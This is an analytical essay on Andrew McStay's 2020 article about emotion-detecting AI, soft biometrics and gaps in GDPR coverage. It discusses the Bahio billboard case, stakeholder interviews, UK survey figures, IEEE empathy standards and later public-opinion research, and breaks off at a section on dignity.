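# Andrew McStay's 2020 article on emotional AI, soft biometrics and privacy

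## Emotional AI and the gap in privacy law that the article examines

Emotional AI is Andrew McStay's term for computer systems that infer people's emotions, moods, attention or intentions from their faces, voices, bodies, words or images, and then act on the result. McStay, a researcher at Bangor University in Wales, published *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* in March 2020, in a special theme of the journal *Big Data & Society* on big data and surveillance. Developers often claim that their software identifies nobody, and McStay (2020) asks what the privacy implications are if that is true.

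European data protection law protects people by regulating data that could identify them, so it may not cover emotional AI that identifies no one. If a camera in a shop window registers a passer-by's frown, adds it to a tally and deletes the picture, the shop may owe that person nothing under the law, not even a notice. McStay expected such cases to become more common. In 2020 he described the technology as embryonic but already present in cars, toys, classrooms, prisons, insurance and border control, with the companies that sell it hoping to put it almost everywhere.

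### From a face to a label

A typical system works in four steps, none of which requires the person's name. First, a sensor such as a camera, microphone or wristband records the person's face, voice, heart rate or the electrical properties of their skin. Software then isolates the relevant part, such as the face within a picture, and measures features such as the position and movement of the mouth and brows. Next, a classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples, converts the measurements into a label such as "happy". Convolutional neural networks usually do this for images, while recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, suit signals that unfold over time. Finally, the operator uses the label, perhaps to change an advert or to tell an insurer how a driver reacts under stress.

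The labels often come from the theory of "basic emotions", which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen developed from the 1970s. *Empathic media and advertising* (McStay, 2016), an earlier article in the same journal, summarises the theory as saying that people everywhere recognise seven emotions from the face: joy, surprise, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and contempt. Ekman and Friesen also catalogued the muscle movements of the face, and much commercial software still uses their catalogue. The vendors know the scheme is crude. Elnar Hajiyev of Realeyes, a company that measures reactions to adverts, told McStay that people often watch adverts with no expression at all, and that some smiles in Japan may indicate a negative emotion.

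Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues set out the deeper objection in a 2019 review that McStay relies on. Software of this kind depends on reverse inference: it treats an expression as proof of the emotion. But how often angry people scowl is a different quantity from how often scowling people are angry. The classifier needs the latter, and that depends on how much scowling people do while concentrating, or squinting into the sun. Barrett and colleagues found that similar facial movements can express more than one kind of emotion, so an observer has to know the situation as well as the face. McStay draws an uncomfortable consequence for privacy. To fix the error a company must collect more context, which may make the system more intrusive than the crude version. (He does think that the AI Now Institute went too far in 2018 when it called the method pseudoscience and linked it to phrenology.)

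Later research has mostly strengthened the objection. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, published in 2021, used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Across 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency, and viewers' inferences from a face changed when they also read the scenario. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reported little evidence of universal emotion perception in two studies in northern Tanzania. However, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 study of 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, described 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Faces therefore carry some information about feeling, but a pattern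 across tens of thousands of videos does not establish what one commuter feels.

Accuracy scores need careful reading for the same reason. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of expressions to 20 volunteers in virtual-reality headsets and asked them to summon each emotion and re-enact it. The classifier chose among six emotions and a neutral state. Using video of the lower face and muscle signals from sensors in the headset, it reached a macro-F1 score of 51% on two people kept out of the training data, against 41% with video alone. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and weights every category equally. The headset hid the eyes and brows, so these figures are weak evidence about software that can see a whole face. More importantly, the classifier was scored on whether it identified the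 expression the volunteer was trying to perform. Even a perfect score would show only that software can recognise a performance, whereas Barrett's objection concerns what people feel.

None of this settles McStay's question, because a system that mislabels a tired face as sad still measures the face and acts on the label.

### Hard and soft biometrics

McStay divides bodily measurements into hard and soft biometrics. Hard biometrics, such as a fingerprint or a face template (a numerical summary of someone's features), can identify a particular person. Soft biometrics are traits that put people into categories, such as an age group or an apparent emotion, without identifying them. He tests the distinction against the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), reasoning that the EU has the world's strictest rules, so if they do not cover emotion sensing, probably no others do.

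Article 4(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data, and McStay reads it as covering information that can identify a person or single them out from others, so that someone can treat them differently. The regulation does not apply to information that is not personal data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allow or confirm the person's "unique identification". Article 9 sets much stricter conditions for biometric data used for that purpose, and the most important of these for emotional AI is explicit consent. The regulation does not contain the word "emotion". McStay concludes that data about emotions can be intimate and sensitive without being personal data in law.

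The provisions leave more middle ground than McStay allows. He says that a soft biometric system that singles someone out "tips into the category of hard biometrics". But singling out is part of the test for personal data, while the narrower test for biometric data requires unique identification. A screen that picks out one shopper, classifies her as bored and shows her something livelier has arguably singled her out, even if it creates nothing the shop could use to recognise her later. The ordinary rules would then apply, including the need for a lawful basis, but not the strict conditions of Article 9.

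The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, made a similar distinction in *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020). It adopted the final version two months before McStay's article appeared. Out-Law News reported the Board's example of a shop that customises adverts by the age and gender its cameras detect. The shop does not process biometric data if the system generates no templates that uniquely identify people, but it does if it stores templates to recognise returning customers at several billboards.

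McStay draws on the Article 29 Working Party's *Avis 3/2012 sur l’évolution des technologies biométriques* (2012) for soft biometrics in European policy. The Working Party, an independent advisory body, was the Board's predecessor, and its opinion covered new biometric technologies. It used the term more narrowly than McStay does, to mean very common traits that cannot clearly identify anyone but that improve the results of other identification systems. Height, for example, might help to narrow down a search by face. The Working Party treated sorting people into groups for its own sake separately, as biometric categorisation, and gave the example of a billboard that shows different adverts according to the viewer's age or sex.

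The difference in wording affects how wide the gap is. The Working Party treated categorisation as a use of biometric data and held that biometric data are in most cases personal data. It also warned that some systems could secretly collect information about emotional states and reveal information about health, which would amount to processing sensitive data. So in 2012 Europe's regulators thought that existing law already covered at least part of the gap. However, their opinion was advisory and interpreted the 1995 directive, which the GDPR has since replaced. The GDPR's requirement of unique identification makes their position harder to defend for a system that only sorts people into categories.

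### The Bahio billboard

The advertising agency M&C Saatchi had already tested the matter informally in London in 2015, when it worked with the outdoor advertising companies Clear Channel and Posterscope to put up a digital billboard advert for a coffee brand called Bahio. Dave Cox of M&C Saatchi told McStay that the agency had invented the brand because it did not want real clients associated with "spooky" advertising.

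Hidden Microsoft Kinect cameras tracked onlookers' facial features and muscles, and software classed each expression as happy, sad or neutral. The system recorded no images of faces. Over a series of views, it replaced elements of the advert that failed to draw a positive response. McStay considered it the first advert to improve itself using machine-collected emotion data.

From the law as it stood, and from guidance on the coming GDPR, he drew three questions. A yes to any of them would bring the billboard under data protection law:

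- Is a person identifiable from the data?
- Does the system give a person a code?
- Does it single a person out in some way, even if nobody could link the result back to a real individual?

By the companies' account, the answer to the questions about identity and codes was no, because the system kept no pictures and pooled the reactions. The question of singling out is harder to dismiss, because the software had to isolate each face to measure it, even though the advert adapted to its audience over time rather than to individual viewers.

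McStay put the case to a senior European Commission official, who asked for anonymity, and to three London lawyers. The official thought the practice was legal without consent if the system did not collect a picture of the face and nobody could link the information to a person, directly or indirectly. This opinion does not settle the question, because it assumes the point in dispute. The official agreed that the drafters of the GDPR had not envisaged widespread facial coding by advertisers.

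Ashley Roughton, a partner at the firm Nabarro, rejected the assumption. He said consent is always required because identification is always possible, "no ifs or buts". He gave the example of a day when only one person stands at the bus stop with the advert. All of that day's data then come from that person, so pooling the data does not protect them. Several interviewees added that a company can often identify people by combining harmless-looking datasets. A reading of "sad" at 8.14 a.m. does not identify anyone by itself, but it could when combined with a record of who used a travel card at that stop. Roughton's argument is strong for quiet streets and small samples but weaker for busy streets. If any conceivable combination of datasets counts as making people identifiable, the law would cover almost all information about people.

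Timothy Pitt-Payne, a barrister who specialises in data protection, took a view of Bahio closer to the Commission official's. Although he had not inspected the technology, he accepted that the campaign used only aggregate information, and he thought its legality depended on whether it singled people out. He was more worried about shops, because a retail system may note a customer's gender and react to each person individually. He also asked why a machine that scans faces should alarm anyone when street fundraisers for charities already do the same to find people who are easy to persuade.

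Daniel Tench, a partner at Olswang, set aside the question of identification. He cited cases about newspaper photographs of the children of J. K. Rowling and Paul Weller, where the complaint was intrusion in a public place, and *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), where distress could count as harm without financial loss. On this view, a passer-by might sue over the billboard for failure to respect their private life. The precedents fit only loosely, because the photographs showed recognisable children, whereas Bahio kept no pictures.

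The lawyers gave these opinions in unpaid conversations for which they had not prepared, and no court had ruled on emotion detection. The nearest thing to a later answer came from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Its *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021) covers both cameras that identify passers-by and cameras that sort them into categories for advertising. It treats both as processing personal and biometric data, because the software typically builds a template of the face before it sorts anyone. If Bahio's software did the same, even for a moment, Roughton was right that the law applied, whether or not consent was the only lawful route. McStay's description does not make clear whether it did. The ICO's position is also hard to reconcile with the European Board's example of the shop that detects age and gender,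 and the ICO's separate guidance on biometric recognition does not cover classification systems.

In 2016, McStay responded by proposing to protect intimacy instead of identity and advising regulators to watch and wait. By 2020 he based his argument on group privacy and dignity, and he wanted regulation soon. His evidence for the 2020 article came from more than 100 interviews, a 2016 workshop with professionals and a survey of 2,068 people in the UK. The "unusual consensus" in its title is that most of the companies, regulators and privacy campaigners he consulted agreed on the need for privacy. It does not extend to the British public as a whole.

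## What companies, regulators and privacy campaigners agreed on

McStay carried out 108 open-ended interviews between 2015 and 2017, each about an hour long. His claim of a consensus rests on the 33 in which emotional AI that does not identify people came up. Twenty-one were with companies, including a household-name social media firm, voice analytics businesses, advertising agencies and an insurer. Six were with privacy campaign groups. The other six were with three law firms, an advertising self-regulator, an association of privacy professionals and an official in the European Commission's digital department.

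That list contains no data protection authority, so the consensus represents regulators less than it seems to. The ICO did send a representative to McStay's workshop, and its staff helped write the interview questions, as McStay explained in his 2016 article. M&C Saatchi, Privacy International and the advertising self-regulator also helped write them. This probably kept the questions relevant to each side, but it also means some of the organisations whose agreement surprised McStay had helped decide what he would ask.

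McStay coded the transcripts by hand, looking for recurring words and themes, and does not report how many of the 33 people took each position. Many of them also spoke anonymously. So readers have to trust his judgement of how broad the agreement was.

### Shared principles and different motives

Everyone McStay interviewed recognised privacy as a concern, and the companies mostly discussed it as a matter of permission. Mike Ambinder of Valve, a games company interested in players' bodily responses, pointed to opt-in consent, where a person agrees before the company collects anything. Kim Du of Emotiv, which makes headsets that record the brain's electrical activity, said "It's your brain data" and complained that makers of wearable devices had no policy guidance. One app developer preferred to process emotions on the phone, because sending the data to the cloud would create a market for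 reselling it.

The companies also had a commercial motive. An interviewee at a global technology firm said that emotion detection had spread slowly mainly because clients feared "a PR backlash", and less because of the technology itself. Gawain Morrison of Sensum, which measures audiences' emotional responses, thought the largest companies were "paranoid about being seen to do the wrong thing". He expected that a newcomer would have to make the technology acceptable first.

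McStay had expected more hostility from the campaigners. Gus Hosein of Privacy International, speaking for himself, said that using soft biometrics to read emotion "freaks me out", and he worried about subtle manipulation. He objected even when the data are not personal, because the system "is still taking something from me". But he saw benefits if people had control and a say in the outcome. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group doubted the industry's claims about anonymity but accepted that there could be "legitimate services" when people deal directly with a company they know. Jeremy Gillula of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also giving a personal view, would not mind a phone that noticed his anger and calmed him down, provided he knew about it and could stop the data leaving the phone. He was more worried about the police, and about courts demanding emotion data in a divorce.

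Much of this agreement concerns products that people own and choose to switch on. Emotiv and Valve can easily ask for permission because their customers have to put on a headset or start a game. Advertisers cannot easily ask a crowd passing a billboard, so the agreement is least informative about the cases that prompted McStay's question.

Twenty-one people attended a workshop on 16 September 2016 at Digital Catapult, a London organisation that supports digital start-ups. Ten came from the technology industry and three from security companies. The others were a psychologist, two legal ethicists, two academics who study surveillance, and one person each from the ICO, the advertising self-regulator and a campaign group. They wrote lists of dos and don'ts, which McStay condensed for everyone to debate.

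The participants agreed that companies should put people first, give them control, respect their autonomy and choice, and have internal and external guidelines. They were unanimous that any use of emotion data should be proportionate to its goal, and that the users' benefit "trumps commercial gain". They also agreed that companies should not base a profile entirely on emotion or collect emotion data covertly, whether or not the system identifies anyone. The rule against covert collection was the most demanding, and would have ruled out the hidden cameras in the Bahio billboard.

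### The dissenters in advertising and retail

Few of the people McStay interviewed in advertising and retail were uneasy about reading emotions in public, as long as the data were not legally personal. Yvonne O'Brien of the advertising group Havas doubted that people cared much about privacy, since they keep using social media services that others call invasive. Rory Sutherland of Ogilvy & Mather called anonymous emotion analytics in public places "absolutely gorgeous" because they could remove small frustrations from daily life, though he wanted them introduced at a pace people accepted. An interviewee from DataXu, which automates advert buying, saw an opportunity in detecting negative moods and said, "Yes, it's manipulative, but that's advertising".

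Views within the sector varied. Two of Sutherland's colleagues said advertisers should avoid using someone's negative mental state to sell to them, although McStay doubted that the industry would refrain. The founders of Strap, an American agency that used data from wearable devices, insisted on opt-in consent for anything "related to wearables and personal", which leaves open how they would treat data that are not personal.

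McStay treats these people as outliers, which overstates the consensus. Advertising and market research are major customers for emotional AI, and some of the technology's makers shared the advertisers' outlook. For example, Realeyes, a facial coding company, saw no problem in working with the retailer Mothercare to track the emotional states of shoppers and the behaviour of shop assistants. This is hard to reconcile with McStay's statement that all his interviewees who worked with voices, faces and bodily measurements felt strongly about opt-in consent.

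### From agreement to regulation

McStay calls the consensus weak because the parties agreed only temporarily and had different motives. The campaigners wanted people to have control for its own sake, whereas the companies also needed to avoid seeming "creepy" to clients, customers and regulators. If the public became used to emotional AI, the companies would have much less reason for restraint. McStay therefore urges governments to regulate while the agreement lasts.

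The interviews do not show agreement on the need for more regulation. No company asked for more legislation. Several complained that the rules were unclear, but a regulator could resolve that by confirming that anonymous emotion tracking is lawful. Gillula was wary of more government regulation because technology changes faster than law, though he wanted independent security audits and a legal duty for companies to tell users how they process their data. Killock wanted better regulation by central institutions. Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, speaking for himself, found it difficult to imagine governments curtailing the technology at all. McStay interprets the workshop's call for "external" guidelines as a call for regulation, but a voluntary code from a trade association would also be external.

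The consensus could still help a legislator, because a company that has publicly praised opt-in consent would find it awkward to lobby against a law requiring it. This affects only when to propose such a law, which would still need a separate justification.

The interviewees may also have told a privacy researcher what he wanted to hear. McStay concedes that their support for opt-in consent might be a tactic to "brush-off a critical interviewer", but replies that companies had to protect their reputations anyway, so consent was in their own interest. This is only half convincing, because a company that worries about its reputation has a reason to endorse consent in an interview whether or not it intends to ask for it. Similarly, McStay found the workshop's strong rules surprising because the participants knew that Digital Catapult would publish an overview, but people who expect publication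 may well sound more principled than usual. The best evidence that reputation affected behaviour is the interviewees' report that large clients were holding back, which was inconvenient for people trying to sell the technology.

### The forecast of ubiquity

The commercial interviewees all thought it inevitable that machines would try to gauge people's feelings, and they expected the practice to grow over the next five to ten years. Gabi Zijderveld of Affectiva, a leading facial coding company, thought much of the technology people use daily would respond to emotion in "maybe five years". Yoram Levanon of Beyond Verbal, which infers emotion from voices, expected it in call centres and market research within five to ten years, and later in robots that care for people at home. They were predicting the future of their own products, and the ten-year period ended in 2026.

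At first, some large companies pulled back from emotion recognition. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the tools in its Azure Face service that infer emotional states, age and gender. It closed them to new customers immediately and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023, as Brandon How reported in *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI*. Microsoft made the change because scientists had not agreed on a definition of emotion, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*. This scientific objection may have influenced Microsoft as much as any fear of seeming creepy.

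Microsoft kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, an app that describes the world to people with visual impairments, as Fortune (2022) reported. McStay's own research group pointed out in Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* that the retirement applied only to Azure Face. For facial recognition, Microsoft only required customers to apply for access, as it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. Its general customers could therefore still get approval to identify people by their faces but not to guess their moods, which reverses the GDPR's priorities.

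Earlier in 2022, the campaign group Fight for the Future urged Zoom not to add "emotion AI" features to video calls, after the company said it was considering them (SiliconANGLE, 2022). McStay had expected such outright opposition from campaigners in 2015 and 2016 but had not found it, so the consensus was weakening among campaigners as well.

By 2026 companies were again showing plenty of interest in emotional AI. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reported that patent records suggested Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta wanted data on how people feel at work, even though the EU's AI Act now bans most biometric emotion recognition in workplaces. Patents don't always lead to products, but the video company Kaltura did launch one in August. IT Business Net's *Kaltura Introduces Real-Time Emotional Intelligence for Agentic Avatars* (2026)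 announced what the company called real-time emotional intelligence for avatars used in marketing, sales and training.

*当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), by the business news outlet 第一财经, covered China's World AI Conference in July. Exhibitors showed a ring that monitors its wearer's emotional health and a tutoring system that adjusts its teaching to the student's emotional state. Manufacturers were also adding voice models to toys, earphones and glasses. But the reporter found that the technology was still at an early stage, and that noise in the hall made its readings less reliable.

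All of this falls short of the ubiquity that Zijderveld predicted. The strongest evidence for her forecast comes from chatbots, which hardly came up in the interviews. McStay's *Intimate Functionality* (2026) describes a 2025 survey for which he and Vian Bakir screened 1,279 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18. About 79% had used an AI companion, a term the survey applied to general chatbots as well as specialised apps. Among the 1,009 users, 78% had used ChatGPT and just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once.

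Chatbots that respond to feelings expressed in words fit McStay's definition of emotional AI, so the industry was roughly right in that sense, though it had mostly imagined sensors that read the body. A teenager who types a secret into a chatbot does so deliberately, often through an account that identifies them, and data protection law plainly applies to such an account. The spread of chatbots is therefore weak evidence of whether anonymous cameras will become common.

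### The IEEE standards on emulated empathy

The workshop's nearest successors are two standards from the IEEE, an international engineering association. Both concern "emulated empathy", technology that imitates human empathy. McStay contributed to the first, IEEE 7014, and chaired the group that wrote the second, IEEE 7014.1.

The IEEE authorised work on 7014 in June 2019 and published the standard five years later. The association describes it as guidance and actions for developing, deploying and decommissioning such systems ethically (IEEE, 2024). Bakir and McStay (2024) say in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?* that it deals mainly with biometric systems, such as software that labels facial expressions. This makes it the closer of the two to the 2020 article.

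While the group was still drafting, its chair, Ben Bland, explained its aims in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*. The group wanted norms for intimate data that go beyond the usual idea of personal data, including meaningful consent and limits on use. Developers would also have to explain to anyone affected how a system selects emotional data and acts on that data. In Technology and Society's *Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (2021), the members worried that companies might use a loosely worded standard for "ethical whitewashing", and they chose to combine normative guidance with tools for self-assessment.

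IEEE 7014.1 covers general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or agents. The IEEE's standards board approved it on 12 February 2026 (IEEE, 2026). It contains 29 recommendations and is based on a distinction between weak empathy (sensing and responding to someone's emotional state) and strong empathy, which adds fellow feeling and a sense of responsibility. Developers should tell users at the start that the system has only weak empathy, and repeat this during long sessions. They should also look for early signs of dependency and direct distressed users to human help. The summary in Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* also includes respect for intimate data, such as emotional and biometric signals.

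Neither standard is law, and 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", the IEEE's term for a document that advises developers but sets no mandatory requirements. In *Emulated Empathy* (2025), McStay argued for combining voluntary standards with regulatory safeguards, and in 2026 he wrote that a standard "counts for little" until regulators refer to it in their codes, procurement rules or guidance. Even then, most of the remedies in 7014.1 would do little for a passer-by in front of a billboard, who never signs up for anything and so never sees a notice.

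## What the UK public said

In November 2015, the polling company ICM Unlimited put five of McStay's questions to 2,068 people online. This survey was separate from his interviews and workshop, which did not include the public. ICM weighted the sample to match the population by age, gender, social class and region, but left out Northern Ireland. The questions were part of an omnibus survey, which covers many unrelated subjects, so ICM had not specifically recruited people interested in privacy.

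Each question described one use of emotional AI. Companies analyse the faces and logos in people's social media pictures to learn how they feel about brands. Games track players' eyes, heart rates and breathing. Films read viewers' faces and alter the story to suit them, and phones respond to the mood in a spoken search. Outdoor adverts, like the Bahio billboard, scan onlookers' faces and change if the reaction is not positive.

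Respondents chose one of four answers each time:

- They were not OK with companies collecting their data in this way.
- They were OK with it if the company anonymised the information, so that nobody could connect it with them, their email address, their phone number or anything else that identified them.
- They were OK with it, and also with companies linking it to personal information about them.
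- They did not know.

Averaged over the five questions, 50.6% were not OK with collection, 30.7% were OK with it if anonymised, 8.3% were OK with a link to their identity and 10.4% did not know. McStay found that answers varied considerably by age, but little by technology, gender, class or region. The last column of the table gives the answers to the billboard question alone, which McStay had published in 2016. All figures except the numbers of people are percentages.

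| Age | People | Not OK | OK if anonymised | OK if linked to identity | Don't know | Not OK with the billboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 248 | 31.4 | 43.1 | 13.7 | 11.8 | 34 |
| 25–34 | 331 | 38.7 | 35.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 42 |
| 35–44 | 393 | 48.6 | 29.0 | 11.7 | 10.7 | 49 |
| 45–54 | 351 | 48.1 | 32.3 | 8.0 | 11.6 | 46 |
| 55–64 | 310 | 62.0 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 9.5 | 60 |
| 65 and over | 434 | 66.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 61 |
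| All | 2,068 | 50.6 | 30.7 | 8.3 | 10.4 | 50 |

### Was it over half?

The 2020 article contains a mistake in its overall results. Beside the averages, McStay prints the number of people who gave each answer: 1,028, 687, 163 and 190. These are exactly the numbers that McStay had given in 2016 for the billboard question alone. Divided by 2,068 they yield 49.7%, 33.2%, 7.9% and 9.2%, which do not match the percentages next to them. The percentages are probably right and the head counts misplaced, because the figures for the six age groups, weighted by the size of each group, do produce an average of 50.6%. (The 2016 table also labels the youngest group 16–24, although the text beneath it refers to people aged 18–24.)

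The slip is small, but it crosses the halfway mark, which matters to McStay. He presents the finding that "over half" of UK citizens are not OK with emotion detection as one of the article's main contributions. For the billboard, the case closest to his question about systems that identify nobody, the figure was just under half.

Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the true average was above or below half. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.506 × 0.494 ÷ 2,068), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 48.4% to 52.8%. Averaging five answers per person narrows this range slightly. Weighting tends to widen it, and the formula ignores any difference between people who answer online surveys and people who do not. It is therefore safe to say "about half" but not "over half". Among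 people who gave an opinion, however, 56.5% were not OK, which is still a majority after allowing for sampling error.

The age gap is much larger than the margins of error. Those margins are wider for single age groups, at about six points for the youngest and four for the oldest, but the average gap in objections between the two groups is 35 points. The gap was 27 points for the billboard alone, so McStay's statement that the oldest respondents were more than twice as likely to object as the youngest is true of the average but not of the billboard.

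### Two ways to read the answers

Only 8.3% accepted having their emotions linked to their identity. A combined 81.3% chose one of the first two answers, wanting either no collection at all or collection without identification. On this reading, the public firmly supported privacy, as did nearly everyone McStay interviewed.

But the companies and campaigners were also willing to accept emotional AI under the right conditions, whereas half the public refused it even with a strong promise of anonymity. McStay therefore sees no reason to think that UK citizens as a whole shared the weak consensus. Readers can easily get the opposite impression from his article, because the abstract lists the survey among its sources and then reports only the agreement among "social stakeholders".

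Both readings have a problem. The consensus was mostly about consent and control, but none of the four survey answers mentioned either. Someone who would happily let a game read their pulse if asked first had no obvious answer to choose. They might have ticked "not OK" because the question described companies collecting data but didn't mention permission. The survey therefore shows that anonymity would not satisfy half the public, but not how many of them would have accepted data collection with opt-in consent.

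Slightly fewer people objected to the billboard than to the other four uses, for which objections averaged about 50.8%. Passers-by can hardly avoid a billboard, so it should have been among the least popular of the five uses if the lack of choice had driven people's objections. The result may mean that consent was not what people had in mind, although anyone who meets five similar questions in a row may simply repeat their first answer.

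### The young

McStay makes an exception for younger people. Among people aged 18–24, 56.8% accepted some form of emotional AI, but only 13.7% accepted a link to their identity. He speculates that they like new technology but remain wary of being identified. He also cites findings from Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, that this generation was the least likely to have read terms and conditions thoroughly but the most likely to have made its social media settings more private. He therefore suggests that young people might belong to the consensus, since they want to use the technology and have a say in how it works.

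This is plausible but goes beyond the survey. The 43.1% who chose the anonymised version may have been content with anonymity alone, which is different from control. The majority of 56.8% is also barely outside the margin of error. McStay is cautious when he reports the result, saying there is "a case to be made", but in his later discussion he says younger people "appear party to the weak consensus".

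McStay also expects opposition to fall in future decades, but whether it does depends on why young people were more accepting. If growing up with the web made them so, they should stay that way as they age and gradually replace older, more sceptical people. If people become warier as they get older, the national average might not change. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, so researchers would need to ask people of the same generation the same questions again some years later.

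### The wording

ICM gave respondents no explanation beyond the questions themselves, so they did not learn how the software works, how often it is wrong, whether it keeps pictures or what the law allows. McStay defends this by saying he wanted ordinary people's reactions to plainly stated proposals. That is reasonable for measuring first impressions, which matter to a company about to put up a billboard. But the survey is a less useful guide to what people would think after hearing the arguments, because opinions about unfamiliar technology can shift easily.

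Several questions also mentioned a benefit: tracking would heighten players' involvement and entertainment in games, personalise a film's story, or let voice devices react appropriately to emotions. None mentioned a risk, though phrases like "scan onlookers' faces" are unflattering. If the wording had a net effect, it probably made people more accepting, so the figures would understate opposition. Surveying people online would also understate it, since this misses those who do not use the internet, and older people were the most opposed.

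The promise in the second answer may have mattered more. Respondents had to imagine information that nobody could link to them by any means, and several of McStay's interviewees doubted that companies could deliver this. Some respondents may have chosen "not OK" because they did not believe the promise, and others because they objected to a machine reading their face whatever happened to the data. McStay's argument for protecting emotion data that identifies nobody depends on the second group, but the survey does not distinguish it from the first.

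### Later surveys in the UK

Later research gives some insight into people's reasons. Vian Bakir, Alexander Laffer, McStay and two colleagues held ten online focus groups with 46 people in 2021. They took participants through a fictional story in which emotional AI appeared in everyday settings such as a bus station, a hire car and a child's toy. *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants found the technology fun or useful. One called emotionally targeted content on Facebook "not really intrusive". Another objected on principle: "It's a human emotion. We own it." Participants also feared that toys would exploit anxious parents, and that emotional profiling on social media would draw vulnerable people into conspiracy theories. The focus groups show that some people object to the use of emotions in itself, but cannot show how many.

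National surveys have continued to find widespread unease. McStay described a UK survey that his Emotional AI Lab carried out in 2020 in *Hello Automated Empathy* (Technology and Society, 2021). In that survey, 66% rejected outright the use of emotion data for political advertising on social media, and 58% rejected the tracking of workers through emails, cameras and voice. Roughly similar shares rejected the other uses, which included smart advertising, schools and cars. These figures are higher than those from 2015, but they are poor evidence that opinion had hardened, because more is at stake in an election or a job than in a film. They also give no sign of the softening McStay expected.

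In the summer of 2022, the lab asked a larger set of 38 questions about ten uses of the technology, including policing, schools, transport and robots. This time the survey began with a sentence explaining what the technology tries to do. McStay, Bakir and colleagues (2023) deposited the results with the UK Data Service as *Emotional AI Survey, UK*. Bakir and colleagues report that most people were uncomfortable with most of the ten uses. They give the sample as 2,068, the same as in 2015. Omnibus surveys often aim for about 2,000 people, so this could be a coincidence, but someone may have copied the old figure. The archive's description of the data does not state the sample size.

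Two of the ten uses have detailed results. When asked about campaigners using deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) and automated social media accounts to promote political and social causes, 19% of respondents were comfortable and 59% were uncomfortable. These figures are weak evidence of attitudes to emotional AI in McStay's sense, because a deepfake does not have to detect anyone's emotions. The researchers also acknowledge that their phrase "digital manipulation tools" may have sounded more negative than they intended.

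The other use was a toy that listens for emotion in a child's voice and adapts its play. Opinion was evenly split when the researchers asked whether it sounded like fun, with 38% comfortable and 34% uncomfortable. Yet 68% had concerns about where the data would go and who could use it, for example to sell the child more toys, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise. Many people therefore liked the toy but also had concerns about it, a combination the 2015 questions could not have shown because they allowed only one answer. However, each statement about the toy combined several worries, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, so the levels of concern may be somewhat inflated.

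The age pattern is broadly similar to that of 2015. On the toy, 44% of people aged 18–24 were comfortable, against 31% of those aged 75 and over. But the most comfortable group was aged 25–34, at 48%, and this group was also the most accepting of deepfakes and bots, at 34% against 29% for the youngest. By 2022 most of the young adults from the 2015 survey had moved into that older group. The results are consistent with those people staying open to the technology as they aged. That would also mean that the young adults who came after them were no more accepting, contrary to what McStay's forecast requires. This is weak evidence at best, because the differences are only four or five points and the questions had changed. Concern about the toy's advice hardly varied with age, at 68% among both the youngest and the oldest.

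### America, and the comparison with facial recognition

Nazanin Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber surveyed nearly 600 people in the United States about 11 settings, including public spaces, workplaces, cars and consumer research. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Feeling unheard* (2025), comfort was low in every setting, though highest in health care. People minded less when the software looked for happiness or surprise. The university emphasises that marginalised groups were less comfortable, but it also reports that people of colour were more comfortable than white people in most settings, with exceptions that included public spaces. McStay did not break down the answers to his 2015 survey by ethnicity or disability, so his finding that only age mattered applies to the few characteristics he examined.

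In a UK survey covered by Biometric Update's *Brits support police use of biometrics technology but only if it's regulated*, around 60% supported the use of technology such as live facial recognition to catch suspects in crowded places. Only 29% supported police use of polygraphs and emotion recognition, the category closest to McStay's subject. A survey the Home Office commissioned in January 2025, reported in *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology*, also found majority support for facial recognition.

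Data protection law is strictest about technology that identifies people, but these respondents were more willing to let the police identify them than read their emotions. That supports McStay's view that identification is not the only thing people care about. However, catching a suspect is an unusually popular purpose, and the question combined emotion recognition with the lie detector, which has a poor reputation. A fairer test would describe the same shop camera to everyone, but tell some people that it recognises faces and others that it reads moods. The ICO's survey of 3,216 people was not designed to make this comparison, as three of its four objectives concerned facial recognition.

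## The case for regulating emotion data that identifies nobody, and the law since 2020

The weak consensus could only help governments decide when to act. McStay's reasons for acting at all form a separate argument, which runs through several parts of the 2020 article. In outline, McStay argues that:

1. Taking people's emotional responses without their consent offends their dignity, even if nobody knows who they are.
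2. Profiling acts on groups, and it can wrong a group as well as its members.
3. Data protection law covers only personal data, so it misses both wrongs when a system identifies nobody.
4. The law should therefore also cover group data about emotions.

### Dignity

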